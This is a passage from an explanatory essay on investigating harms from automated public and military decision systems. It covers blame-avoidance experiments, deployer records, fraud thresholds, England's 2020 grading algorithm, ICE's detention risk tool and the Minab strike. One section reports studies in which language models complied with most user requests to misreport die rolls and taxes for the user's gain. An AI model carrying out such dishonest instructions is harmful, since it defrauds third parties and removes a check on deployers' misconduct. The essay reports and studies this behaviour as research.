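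The first experiment used two samples of American adults, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents blamed a judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or overruling it (about 6 per cent) than for deciding alone. They also put some blame on the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. They did not react significantly differently to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a probation officer, and none of this affected whether they would vote for the judge.

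These effects are small, and in the second experiment, with 1,423 people, they were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm gave the judge no protection from blame, and that the extra blame is doubtful. One possible reason for any extra blame is that many respondents in the second experiment thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment. Those respondents assigned more blame, and one commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is not very robust.

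An experiment in the Netherlands came closer to the cases in which public bodies have harmed people on a large scale. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey of 2,483 people that compared reactions to discrimination by algorithms and by human staff in public services. Respondents did not hold the public body to a lower standard when an algorithm had discriminated. But they assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had.

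The last result fits the newspaper study of European Union policies, in which governments attracted less blame after enlisting an outside delegate. The reason must be partly different, because newspapers wrote less about an outside delegate, whereas survey respondents are shown the story regardless of who built the software. Perhaps respondents thought that a public body had less control over a product it had bought. That would be wrong in Southtown, where the town, not the supplier, chose the setting.

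One likely reason delegation protected the Zurich players but not the judges and public bodies is that the judges took advice but still made the decision themselves, and respondents could see who had signed the order. The Zurich players handed the whole choice to a person who was free to be fair and who would lose money if punished. An algorithm can't be made to lose anything, so blaming it instead of an official may not satisfy anybody. Southtown is between the two situations, since its software ended people's support without an official deciding each case, but officials had already settled how it would decide.

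The judges' mistake was also that they were too lenient. Ozer and colleagues could not test a case in which a judge jailed someone unnecessarily, because nobody would know whether that person would have offended again. The households in Southtown were harmed by a decision that was too harsh, and people may judge such mistakes differently, especially if they think the victims were probably cheating.

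### Whether delegators behave worse

An excuse could affect conduct even if observers reject it. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to the delegating player feeling less responsible and the agent feeling that he is just carrying out orders.

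Unlike in Hamman's experiment, delegation in the Zurich game hardly changed how often the receivers lost, though it did change who took the blame. When receivers could punish, 63 per cent of groups ended with the fair division if the first player had to choose, and 61 per cent did if the first player could delegate. The results may differ because Hamman's players could hire their agents, and so could favour those who shared little, while first players in Zurich had to accept whoever was in their group. Sixty per cent of the Zurich delegates chose fairly.

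Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, replaced the human agent with a machine and varied how people could instruct it. In their first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll they earned one cent if the reported number was a one, two cents if it was a two, and so on up to six cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to use a machine, in one of three ways. The results were:

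| Method of reporting | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls in person | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each of the six numbers | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Choosing one of three sets of examples to train the machine | Choosing the set with accurate reports | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Turning the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |

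A second study, of 801 people, again had some participants report the rolls in person but let the rest choose whether to use the machine. About half of those with the choice used it, and among them the pattern was almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could avoid spelling out the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit states only a preference and can leave the machine to work out what that requires, while someone who writes a rule to report every die roll of one as a six has put the lie in writing. Even the people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not predicted.

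The dial clearly encouraged cheating. Only 15 per cent of participants chose the honest setting, but the share who set out to cheat was probably lower than 85 per cent. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time. Some participants who chose a middle setting may also not have meant anything very dishonest by it. Köbis and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their main findings held when they compared the die rolls that the machine would report, which takes account of how far each person turned the dial, and when they changed the labels to say how much to prioritise profit.

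The die-roll studies show that people with an incentive to cheat make use of vagueness when a machine's controls allow it, and deployers may use vague instructions in the same way. In the version of Northtown where officials typed only "reduce overpayments", the vagueness looked like carelessness, but it could also have been a convenient way to avoid writing down a method they would be ashamed of. The studies do not show that any particular official thought this way.

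People can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose between agents after seeing how each had reported past rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Nobody has to give an improper instruction, as in the earlier hypothetical where Southtown tests three products and buys the one that removes the most households.

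When participants had to write instructions in ordinary language, using a machine made less difference to what they asked for. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between the two kinds of agent. A fourth study used a tax task, in which participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85 per cent of the income and machines 83 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

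The human and machine agents differed much more. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though complying earned them more money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied with about 60 per cent in the tax task and about 95 per cent in the die-roll task. These models are now old, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers reduced the models' compliance most by adding an explicit ban on the particular false report to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked much less well on the three models other than GPT-4.

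Southtown's clerks could have refused to apply the changed rule or shown the memo to a reporter. If officials replace clerks with a system that seldom refuses, they lose a check on their own conduct, even if their requests are no worse than before. This is true whether or not anyone blames the machine.

### Why officials and managers use algorithms

None of this shows that officials adopt algorithms to escape blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, looked for that motive in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where the criminal justice system had adopted COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. They interviewed six people, including court officials, lawyers and county administrators. They expected avoiding blame to matter a great deal, because a judge who releases someone dangerous is easy to blame.

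None of the six mentioned it as a reason for using the tool. They said the tool replaced guesswork with research, and one compared the old way of deciding to throwing a dart at a board. Several said judges and prosecutors had become more willing to keep low-risk people out of jail. Some also mentioned the cost of imprisonment, which had come up when the county was planning a new jail.

Hartmann and Wenzelburger did not ask directly about blame, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have chosen not to mention it. Some of the answers fit either motive. One interviewee valued being able to say "with a clear conscience" that a decision had used the available information. Hartmann and Wenzelburger also heard that judges now ask whether anyone has done a COMPAS assessment, and that a lawyer who has to answer no had "better have a reason". That may be good practice, but it also means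 that only leaving out the score requires an explanation. Six interviews in one enthusiastic county can't show which motive was stronger, but they are a good reason not to assume the worse one.

Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail records in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision went wrong. But judges might also have followed the recommendation because they trusted it, and the records alone can't distinguish these explanations.

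An experiment can separate trust in an advisor from use of the advisor as cover by creating a situation where the two lead to different choices. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking aids. Each received a forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers deliberately made the forecast bad, so managers who cared about accuracy, and the small bonus tied to it, had reason to correct it. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10 per cent would have to write a justification. But some managers learned that they could skip the justification if they left the advice unchanged, which let them shift the blame to the advisor.

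Managers adjusted the human expert's forecast by 5.05 per cent on average when they could not blame the expert, but by only 2.76 per cent when they could. Being able to blame the AI did not shrink their adjustments in the same way. They changed its forecast by 5.18 per cent without that excuse and 5.99 per cent with it. The managers who did use the AI as cover tended to be those who found it socially competent, meaning they felt comfortable interacting with it. The groups were small (only 23 managers had a human expert they could blame), and the difference between human and machine narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the pattern suggests that these managers doubted a machine would be a convincing scapegoat. If so, that could change as people get used to systems that converse and explain their output.

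Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested whether people hand dismissals to an algorithm more readily than promotions, as they would be expected to if they also used machines to escape unpleasant decisions. The participants, 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany, imagined that they were executives predicting the performance of ten employees. Some of their predictions would decide who was promoted, and others who was dismissed. Participants gave the task to the algorithm in 25 per cent of the dismissal cases and 21 per cent of the promotion cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. Distrust of the algorithm had a larger effect. Thirty per cent of those who had not seen the algorithm at work used it, compared with 15 per cent of those who had watched it make predictions and errors, although it was about as accurate as they were.

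Participants in that experiment only imagined the dismissals and faced no angry employees, so it is a weak test of whether people want to avoid blame. But it does identify a risk that a real official would also consider, which is that delegating a decision to a bad system may lead to a second scandal about the system.

### From the laboratory to a scandal

The experiments suggest that blaming an algorithm is a poor defence when the public knows who relied on it, but that being able to delegate can make people behave worse. An excuse that fails after a scandal may still have helped to cause it, because somebody expected it to work. None of the experiments tested this whole sequence with the same people. The best evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment involves human delegates, while the best evidence that vague instructions to machines encourage cheating comes from a game in which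 no one could punish the cheats. Participants in that game may mainly have wanted an excuse that would satisfy themselves. Köbis and colleagues asked them about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern.

The stakes were also much lower than in a benefits office, since participants in the die-roll studies could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls. An official with a budget to balance has much more to gain from a hidden goal and much more to lose if it comes out, and it is hard to say which would influence them more. A further difficulty is that, in an organisation, the person who sets a system's dial may be following a hint from someone else.

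A more serious limitation is that surveys tell respondents what happened. Readers of the drunk-driving story knew that an algorithm was involved, what it had recommended and what the judge did next. People in Southtown knew only that new software was catching ineligible claims. The surveys therefore measured whether people forgive an official who relied on a machine, but Southtown's officials were trying to mislead people about who had made the choice. A survey also ensures that people hear about the harm, whereas a real harm may never get public attention. And public blame may have no consequences for officials. Residents can be furious for years without anyone losing a job or repaying a household.

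A hostile public reaction doesn't help an investigator rule out that the officials were counting on the excuse, and the use of an algorithm alone isn't evidence that they were. The form of the instruction is more informative, particularly if the deployer chose a broad target when they could have specified a rule. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A spoken hint to a clerk can leave no record, but a setting, a prompt or a set of training examples may still be on file.

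## First step: find out what the deployer asked for

An inquiry into Southtown would start with documents written before the evictions, because officials can describe their aims differently afterwards. A request usually begins in ordinary language, as a policy or a savings target, and ends as a specification, meaning everything that tells a system what to do. People can change the request at any stage, so an investigator needs records from several stages.

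### What each kind of record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial direction or council vote | Who set the goal, and what they were willing to sign | How anyone turned the goal into settings |
| Budget target | What result people were counting on, and since when | Whether they knew how the system would achieve it |
| Tender document or contract | What the deployer asked a vendor for, and what it would pay for | What the vendor delivered |
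| Objective function (the quantity that training pushes a system to raise or lower) | What counted as success for the system | Whether those who approved it understood it |
| Weights and thresholds | How much each factor counted, and where the cut-off fell | Why someone chose those numbers |
| Training labels (the answers attached to past cases, which a system learns to reproduce) | What the system learned to treat as correct | Whether anyone noticed a mismatch with the goal |
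| Prompt | The exact words a language model received | How the model read them |
| Change log | Who changed a setting, and when | The reason, unless somebody wrote it down |

Suppose Southtown's budget, passed in March, already counts on savings equal to four thousand households' rent support, and the software starts work in June. In that case, someone settled the result before the system examined any claims. This doesn't prove that anybody ordered an improper method, because a finance officer may have believed a vendor's honest estimate. But the investigator now has a date and can ask where the figure came from.

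Contracts can be revealing for a similar reason. If a town pays its vendor for every claim the software ends, and deducts nothing when a household wins its claim back on appeal, the vendor earns as much from a wrong cut as from a right one. The town agreed to pay for wrong cuts, even though it may not have wanted them.

Training labels are easy to overlook because they seem to be plain facts about the past. Suppose a town trains a system to find fraud, and its staff have labelled as "fraud" every old case in which they stopped a payment, even if they later apologised and restored it. The system will learn to find people whose payments the town tends to stop, and its engineers could truthfully report that it reproduces the labels very well. Prompts are usually easier to interpret because they are in ordinary language, like the one US officials used to choose which humanities grants to cancel.

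### When records conflict

To learn what instructions a system had on a particular day, an investigator should rely on the settings in force that day, even if every policy document describes something else. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) cites a Colorado benefits system that made decisions using more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. It ended the Medicaid cover of breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. Anyone who read only the statutes would have misunderstood the software's instructions.

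Settings are a poorer guide to what people wanted. The most reliable records of that are usually the ones officials wrote for colleagues who had to act on them. An email telling staff how to apply a new rule has to be fairly accurate or the staff will get it wrong, whereas a press release can be vague without causing trouble for its author. Internal records still call for some caution, since officials sometimes write memos mainly to protect themselves.

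If a setting does not match the published policy, someone either made a mistake or hid a change. A mistake is probably the better starting assumption. Calo and Citron report that programmers who embedded erroneous rules in public benefits systems did so more often through mistake or inattention than through malice. A change log can help distinguish a mistake from a hidden change. A wrong rule that dates from the system's original setup looks like a typing error. It is more suspicious if an official who knew the published rule edited a correct setting months later and did not tell the council. The deployer's response to the first complaint also helps, because people who have made an honest mistake usually want to correct it.

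### When nobody kept records

There are often few records to compare. Calo and Citron note that people found automated benefits decisions hard to challenge because the systems lacked audit trails, the records that let someone trace a decision to its reasons. In Arkansas, where an algorithm cut the home care of disabled people, state officials admitted in litigation that they did not know how it worked, and its creators and vendors could not or would not explain it. Because poor record-keeping is common, a missing record is weak evidence that anyone was hiding something. It is stronger evidence if the same office keeps careful logs of everything else, if the law required it to keep this one, or if somebody deleted the record after the complaints began.

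An investigator can still recover part of a lost specification from what the system does, for example by giving it invented claims that differ in only one respect. The investigator can also compare decisions from before and after a suspected rule change to check whether it happened. Neither method shows why someone chose the rule.

A deployer that says a system departed from its instructions should have to produce them. If it can't, its claim of misalignment is unproven, but that doesn't prove the deployer had a hidden goal. The right conclusion may be that nobody can now tell what the deployer asked for, and that the deployer is responsible for this.

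### How a threshold carries a policy choice

Settings deserve this much attention because a number that looks technical can determine who bears the burden of a policy. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2,000 commit fraud. Software gives each claimant a risk score, and the office must choose the score above which it flags claimants for investigation.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Difference |
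|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,800 | 18,200 | 14,400 |
| Frauds missed | 800 | 200 | 600 fewer |

The loose threshold catches 600 more frauds than the strict one and wrongly flags 14,400 more people. Whoever chose it accepted flagging 24 more innocent people for each extra fraud caught.

The software is the same and works equally well in both columns. An auditor who checked only whether it calculated the scores correctly would pass it at either setting, because the mathematics doesn't determine how many innocent people it is worth investigating to catch one more fraud. The council should decide that, but in many offices a data analyst does so by typing in a number.

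Officials could also use these figures to mislead the public. They could announce that the software now catches 90 per cent of fraud instead of 60 per cent. If a councillor asked about errors, they could reply that the office wrongly flags about ten people for each fraud it catches. Both statements are true, but the second averages over everyone flagged, including those whom the strict threshold would have flagged anyway. Loosening the threshold led the office to wrongly flag 24 more people for each additional fraud it caught.

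How much we can conclude about an official from their choice of threshold depends on what they had seen. An official who had these figures and chose the loose threshold knowingly accepted that it would flag 24 innocent households for each extra fraud it caught. One who never asked for the figures accepted the false flags without finding out how many there would be, and so did an office that left the threshold at the vendor's default. It also matters what happens to people once the office flags them. Few would defend stopping the rent support of 24 innocent households to catch one more fraud, though many would defend making 24 unnecessary phone calls.

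### England's exam grades in 2020

Requests are seldom documented as fully as the one behind the grades that English students received in summer 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), dated 31 March, is a formal direction from the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, to Ofqual, the exams regulator. Schools would judge what their students could have achieved, and Ofqual would standardise the results. Williamson wrote that Ofqual should ensure "as far as is possible" that standards were maintained and that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years", which meant avoiding sudden grade inflation. He also said that the letter would be published.

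Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to the direction, and opened a public consultation on how to standardise the grades. Its later report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the method. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the model took the school's results in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them if the 2020 students had stronger or weaker earlier results. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

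Ofqual gives the example of a school where 89 students took a subject over three years and 17 of them, or 19 per cent, got an A or better. If this year's class of 30 had similar earlier results, about six of them would get an A or better, however many the teachers had put forward, though the teachers decided which six.

This method is unreliable for small classes, because the past results of a handful of students are a poor guide to the results of the next handful. Ofqual therefore measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's number of students and the number in the past data, which stays low if either number is low. If the harmonic mean was below 5, students received the grades their teachers had given. If it was above 15, the model alone determined how many of each grade the class received. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past students had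 a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 per cent and the model for 70.

Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it knew that relying on their grades in small classes would raise results there. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep national results level, but rejected this as unfair to their students and accepted some inflation. It also simulated three pairs of thresholds on 2019 data. Thresholds of 1 and 10 would raise the share of A grades or better by about 0.4 percentage points, 5 and 15 by 0.9, and 10 and 20 by 1.5. Ofqual chose the middle pair. This was the same kind of decision as the fraud threshold, but Ofqual estimated the inflation beforehand and wrote down its reasons.

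The choice had visible effects. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools had classes in the smallest group, and the share of students with the top grade, A*, was 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9 per cent of schools had such classes, and the share was 0.2 points above the prediction. The share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 points in independent schools and by 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges, and small classes probably explain part of that gap.

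The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the A level grades that teachers had submitted, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised the rest. Nearly all the reductions were by a single grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

The model largely did what Williamson had directed. In 2019, 25.2 per cent of A level grades were A or better. The teachers' grades would have raised this to 37.7 per cent, while the model's raised it to 27.6 per cent. That was still a larger rise than usual, but most of it came from Ofqual's decisions to trust teachers' grades for small classes and to give students the benefit of the doubt. Ofqual said it was "inevitable" that grades would be lower than the teachers', given the teachers' optimism and the ministerial direction.

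The model matched what Williamson had asked for less closely in one respect. He had also written that results should be based on schools' judgements of their students' ability, but in larger classes the model used only the teachers' ranking and ignored the grades they proposed. He had not told Ofqual to rely on each school's past results. A strong student at a school with a weak record therefore had grounds to object to the regulator's design as well as the minister's goal, even though the model had not malfunctioned.

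On 13 August, when students received their A level results, Williamson seemed to agree. He wrote in the Department for Education's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August* that the exam boards had standardised the grades "in line with my Direction of 31 March". After widespread protests, the plan was dropped in favour of teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) dates that decision to 17 August, and its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students kept the calculated grade where it was higher. Later that month the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

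The model was not a mutant, because it had not changed and its designers had described in detail what it would do. The phrase is better understood as the presentational kind of blame avoidance, since it drew attention away from a choice that the government had made in writing. The government called its policy a malfunction only when it became unpopular. The case is unusual because the choice was never hidden and was quite defensible. If grades had risen as far as teachers proposed, students from other years would have competed for jobs and university places with lower grades for the same work.

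Ofqual was more direct about the following year, so anyone who dislikes its decision knows whom to argue with. In *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* (2020), Stacey, then head of the regulator, wrote that Ofqual would put public confidence ahead of maintaining standards, and that students in 2021 would need less knowledge than students in 2019 to get the same grade.

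### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

A second case also involves a change to a system's settings, but this time the agency denied having the policy that the change served. In 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for immigration violations, began using a computerised risk assessment to help officers decide which people to detain while their cases were pending. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of records obtained from ICE, describes the tool as meant to discourage officers from detaining people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee.

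At first, the tool could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit, ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017. After that, the tool could recommend only detention without bond or referral to a supervisor.

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued in 2020 on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained. Their brief, *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), quotes the message ICE sent its field offices on 6 June 2017 about the change: "All recommendations provided by RCA will now be compliant". RCA is ICE's abbreviation for the tool, and "compliant" refers to that year's presidential orders for harsher immigration enforcement. The brief is one side's argument,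 but the message is ICE's own, sent to the people who would use the tool.

The brief also describes a less obvious change to the scoring. Before June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 received 14 risk points for it, those who had entered earlier received none, and those with an unknown entry date received one. Afterwards, ICE appears to have given all of them 14. A total of 10 put a person in the high-risk category, so unlawful entry alone could now put someone there even after twenty years of living in New York. Someone who saw only the scores might have thought that ICE was arresting more dangerous people.

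*Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) gives the release rates, which come from data that the NYCLU obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the New York office released about 16 per cent of the people it arrested and set a bond for another 13 per cent. From 6 June 2017 to September 2019, it released under 2 per cent and set a bond for under 0.1 per cent. Among people whom the tool rated as a low risk of both flight and danger, the share released or given a bond fell from about 47 per cent to about 4 per cent.

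ICE mainly argued that it had no policy of refusing release. An official declared that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. Hellerstein, the federal judge, replied that ICE had not even alleged that this proportion rose sharply around 2017, so the proportion could not explain a sudden fall in releases. He wrote that "the agency cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". At the end of March 2020 he ordered the office to stop applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

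Hellerstein inferred a policy from results, but his inference was sounder than reasoning backwards from harm because he compared the same office before and after a date, under the same law, and considered the other explanations that ICE offered. The tool's settings had also changed at about that time. His finding was still preliminary. He held that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and the parties settled before a trial.

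The tool only gave advice, which officers could reject, so the settings probably don't account for the whole fall. They are still good evidence of what ICE wanted, because ICE deliberately removed the option to recommend release and announced the change to every field office. ICE also never argued that a blanket refusal would be lawful. The case is therefore close to Southtown's, in that the deployer pursued a goal it would not defend, although the presidential orders behind ICE's goal were public.

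The settlement, reached in March 2022, required officers to consider release in every case, record their reasons and undergo training, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). It changed very little, and Newsday reports that Hellerstein later found ICE in breach of it because the office had released 0.8 per cent of people and set a bond for 0.4 per cent between March 2022 and February 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records that the plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release between January 2024 and February 2025. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the judge ordered a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance.

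Most of that period fell under President Biden, whose administration had not issued the 2017 orders. A practice can continue after the people who asked for it have left, and an investigator then has to find out who knew about it and left it in place.

The government now openly defends a broader version. Under the Trump administration's current policy, the authorities can hold unauthorised immigrants without bond until their cases end, even if they were already living in the country (Law360, *Justices To Review Trump's No-Bond Migrant Detention Policy*). Hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy (Villagran, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*, 2026). On 1 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review it (Associated Press, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants*, 2026). Being open doesn't make the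 policy less harsh, but people no longer have to read a scoring table to find out that it exists.

### When the goal is vague

When an instruction is as loose as "reduce overpayments", the next step is to find the first record in which somebody made it precise, because that person decided what it meant. It may have been a vendor's engineer or a junior analyst. If nobody made it precise, a language model may have had to choose an interpretation by itself.

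Vagueness often has an innocent explanation. Williamson's phrase "as far as is possible" did not specify how much grade inflation was too much, but a minister has good reason to leave that to a regulator with statisticians. Ofqual then published its answer, including the thresholds for small classes. A council may also settle on a vague phrase because its members could not agree on a more precise one, or because nobody yet knows what a new system can do.

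ICE's conduct after the injunction is harder to excuse, because ICE had a precise instruction and tried to replace it with a vague one that, by its own account, it was already obeying. Judge Hellerstein had set the standard as the practices in use before 6 June 2017. In May 2020 ICE asked him to substitute a ban on denying release "as a blanket matter" without individual decisions. He refused, calling the wording "useless" because it did not identify the conduct he was forbidding. According to the plaintiffs' brief, an ICE official testified that November that the office's training had told staff only that they could not have a no-release policy. The office maintained that it had no such policy, so it had changed nothing except to add a worksheet.

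A similar preference would be telling in a benefits office. Officials who specify the savings to the nearest thousand pounds but leave "ineligible" undefined have shown that they can be precise. It is also suspicious if they had a published rule but gave the system a slogan instead, or if an engineer asked them which reading they meant and they did not answer. The die-roll experiments, in which vague controls encouraged cheating, suggest that officials could be tempted to exploit vagueness. But none of these signs is conclusive. For example, a busy official may have forgotten to reply to the engineer.

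Timing can settle some of the doubt. Officials who typed "reduce overpayments" may not have known at first that the system would count scattered months. Once they have seen a report showing that it does and that four thousand households are losing their rent money, they know what their instruction means in practice. If they then leave the wording alone, they have chosen that meaning, even if the vagueness began as an oversight.

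Some goals can't be worded precisely. The law that governs ICE requires a judgment about each person, so the settlement could not have set a quota of releases. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) notes that the settlement did not require a particular outcome for any arrest, and only barred a blanket "no-release" policy. But it also required regular reports to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the figures in them later allowed the judge to find that the office had not changed. A deployer whose goal is vague for honest reasons can similarly decide in advance what it will count and which result would make it stop. For "reduce overpayments", it could count the households that win their support back on appeal.

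## Second step: test whether the system did what it was asked

Before comparing the system's decisions with the instruction it was given, it is worth checking whether the AI was a cause of the harm. Sometimes it had little to do with it, and months spent studying its behaviour are then wasted and may suit whoever was at fault.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

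Many people suspected AI. The US military was planning its attacks with the Maven Smart System, a program from the company Palantir that gathers intelligence in one place, suggests targets and helps to plan strikes. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, to summarise documents (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how far the military had relied on AI. An entry in the OECD's online list of AI incidents, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), classifies the bombing as a harm caused by AI, but the entry was written by a machine, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as its official view.

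Military records already described this building, wrongly, as a military site, so nobody needed Maven to recognise it. Suspecting Maven was still reasonable. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in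 a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site as a target to Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to a New York Times report relayed in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

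Officials told the Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause. Albergotti argued in March that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images and even an internet search would have found the school. Human reviewers could have asked for such a comparison in the last day or two before the strike, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

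Later reporting suggested that blaming humans and not AI was too simple. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven had used the outdated record and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to draw up a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

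Maven passed on a wrong label that it had not created, and it may have made the error harder to catch. Without Maven, the building would still have been on the list, and American forces have often made this kind of mistake without such software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. But a slower campaign would not have struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and somebody might have had time to look at a recent photograph.

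### What anyone had asked Maven to do

Whether Maven contributed and whether it departed from its instructions are separate questions. If its job was to recommend sites that the database listed as military, it did its job. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the AI systems used in the war had largely performed as programmed.

According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had also expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Some users' expectations aren't a specification, so settling who is right would require the contract and the design documents. If those called for a warning about old data, Maven malfunctioned, and if they did not, the staff misunderstood what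 the system was supposed to do.

According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether this platform was Maven. But if the account is correct, at least one piece of software did what it was supposed to do and people overrode it.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for features that protect civilians in their AI tools "so they don't get them". If nobody asked for these features, a system that lacks them hasn't departed from its instructions. People also made the other choices that reporters have described. A former branch chief at a Pentagon office for protecting civilians told the Associated Press that Hegseth shrank the office, which ended its work on updating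 the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not strike. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the attack.

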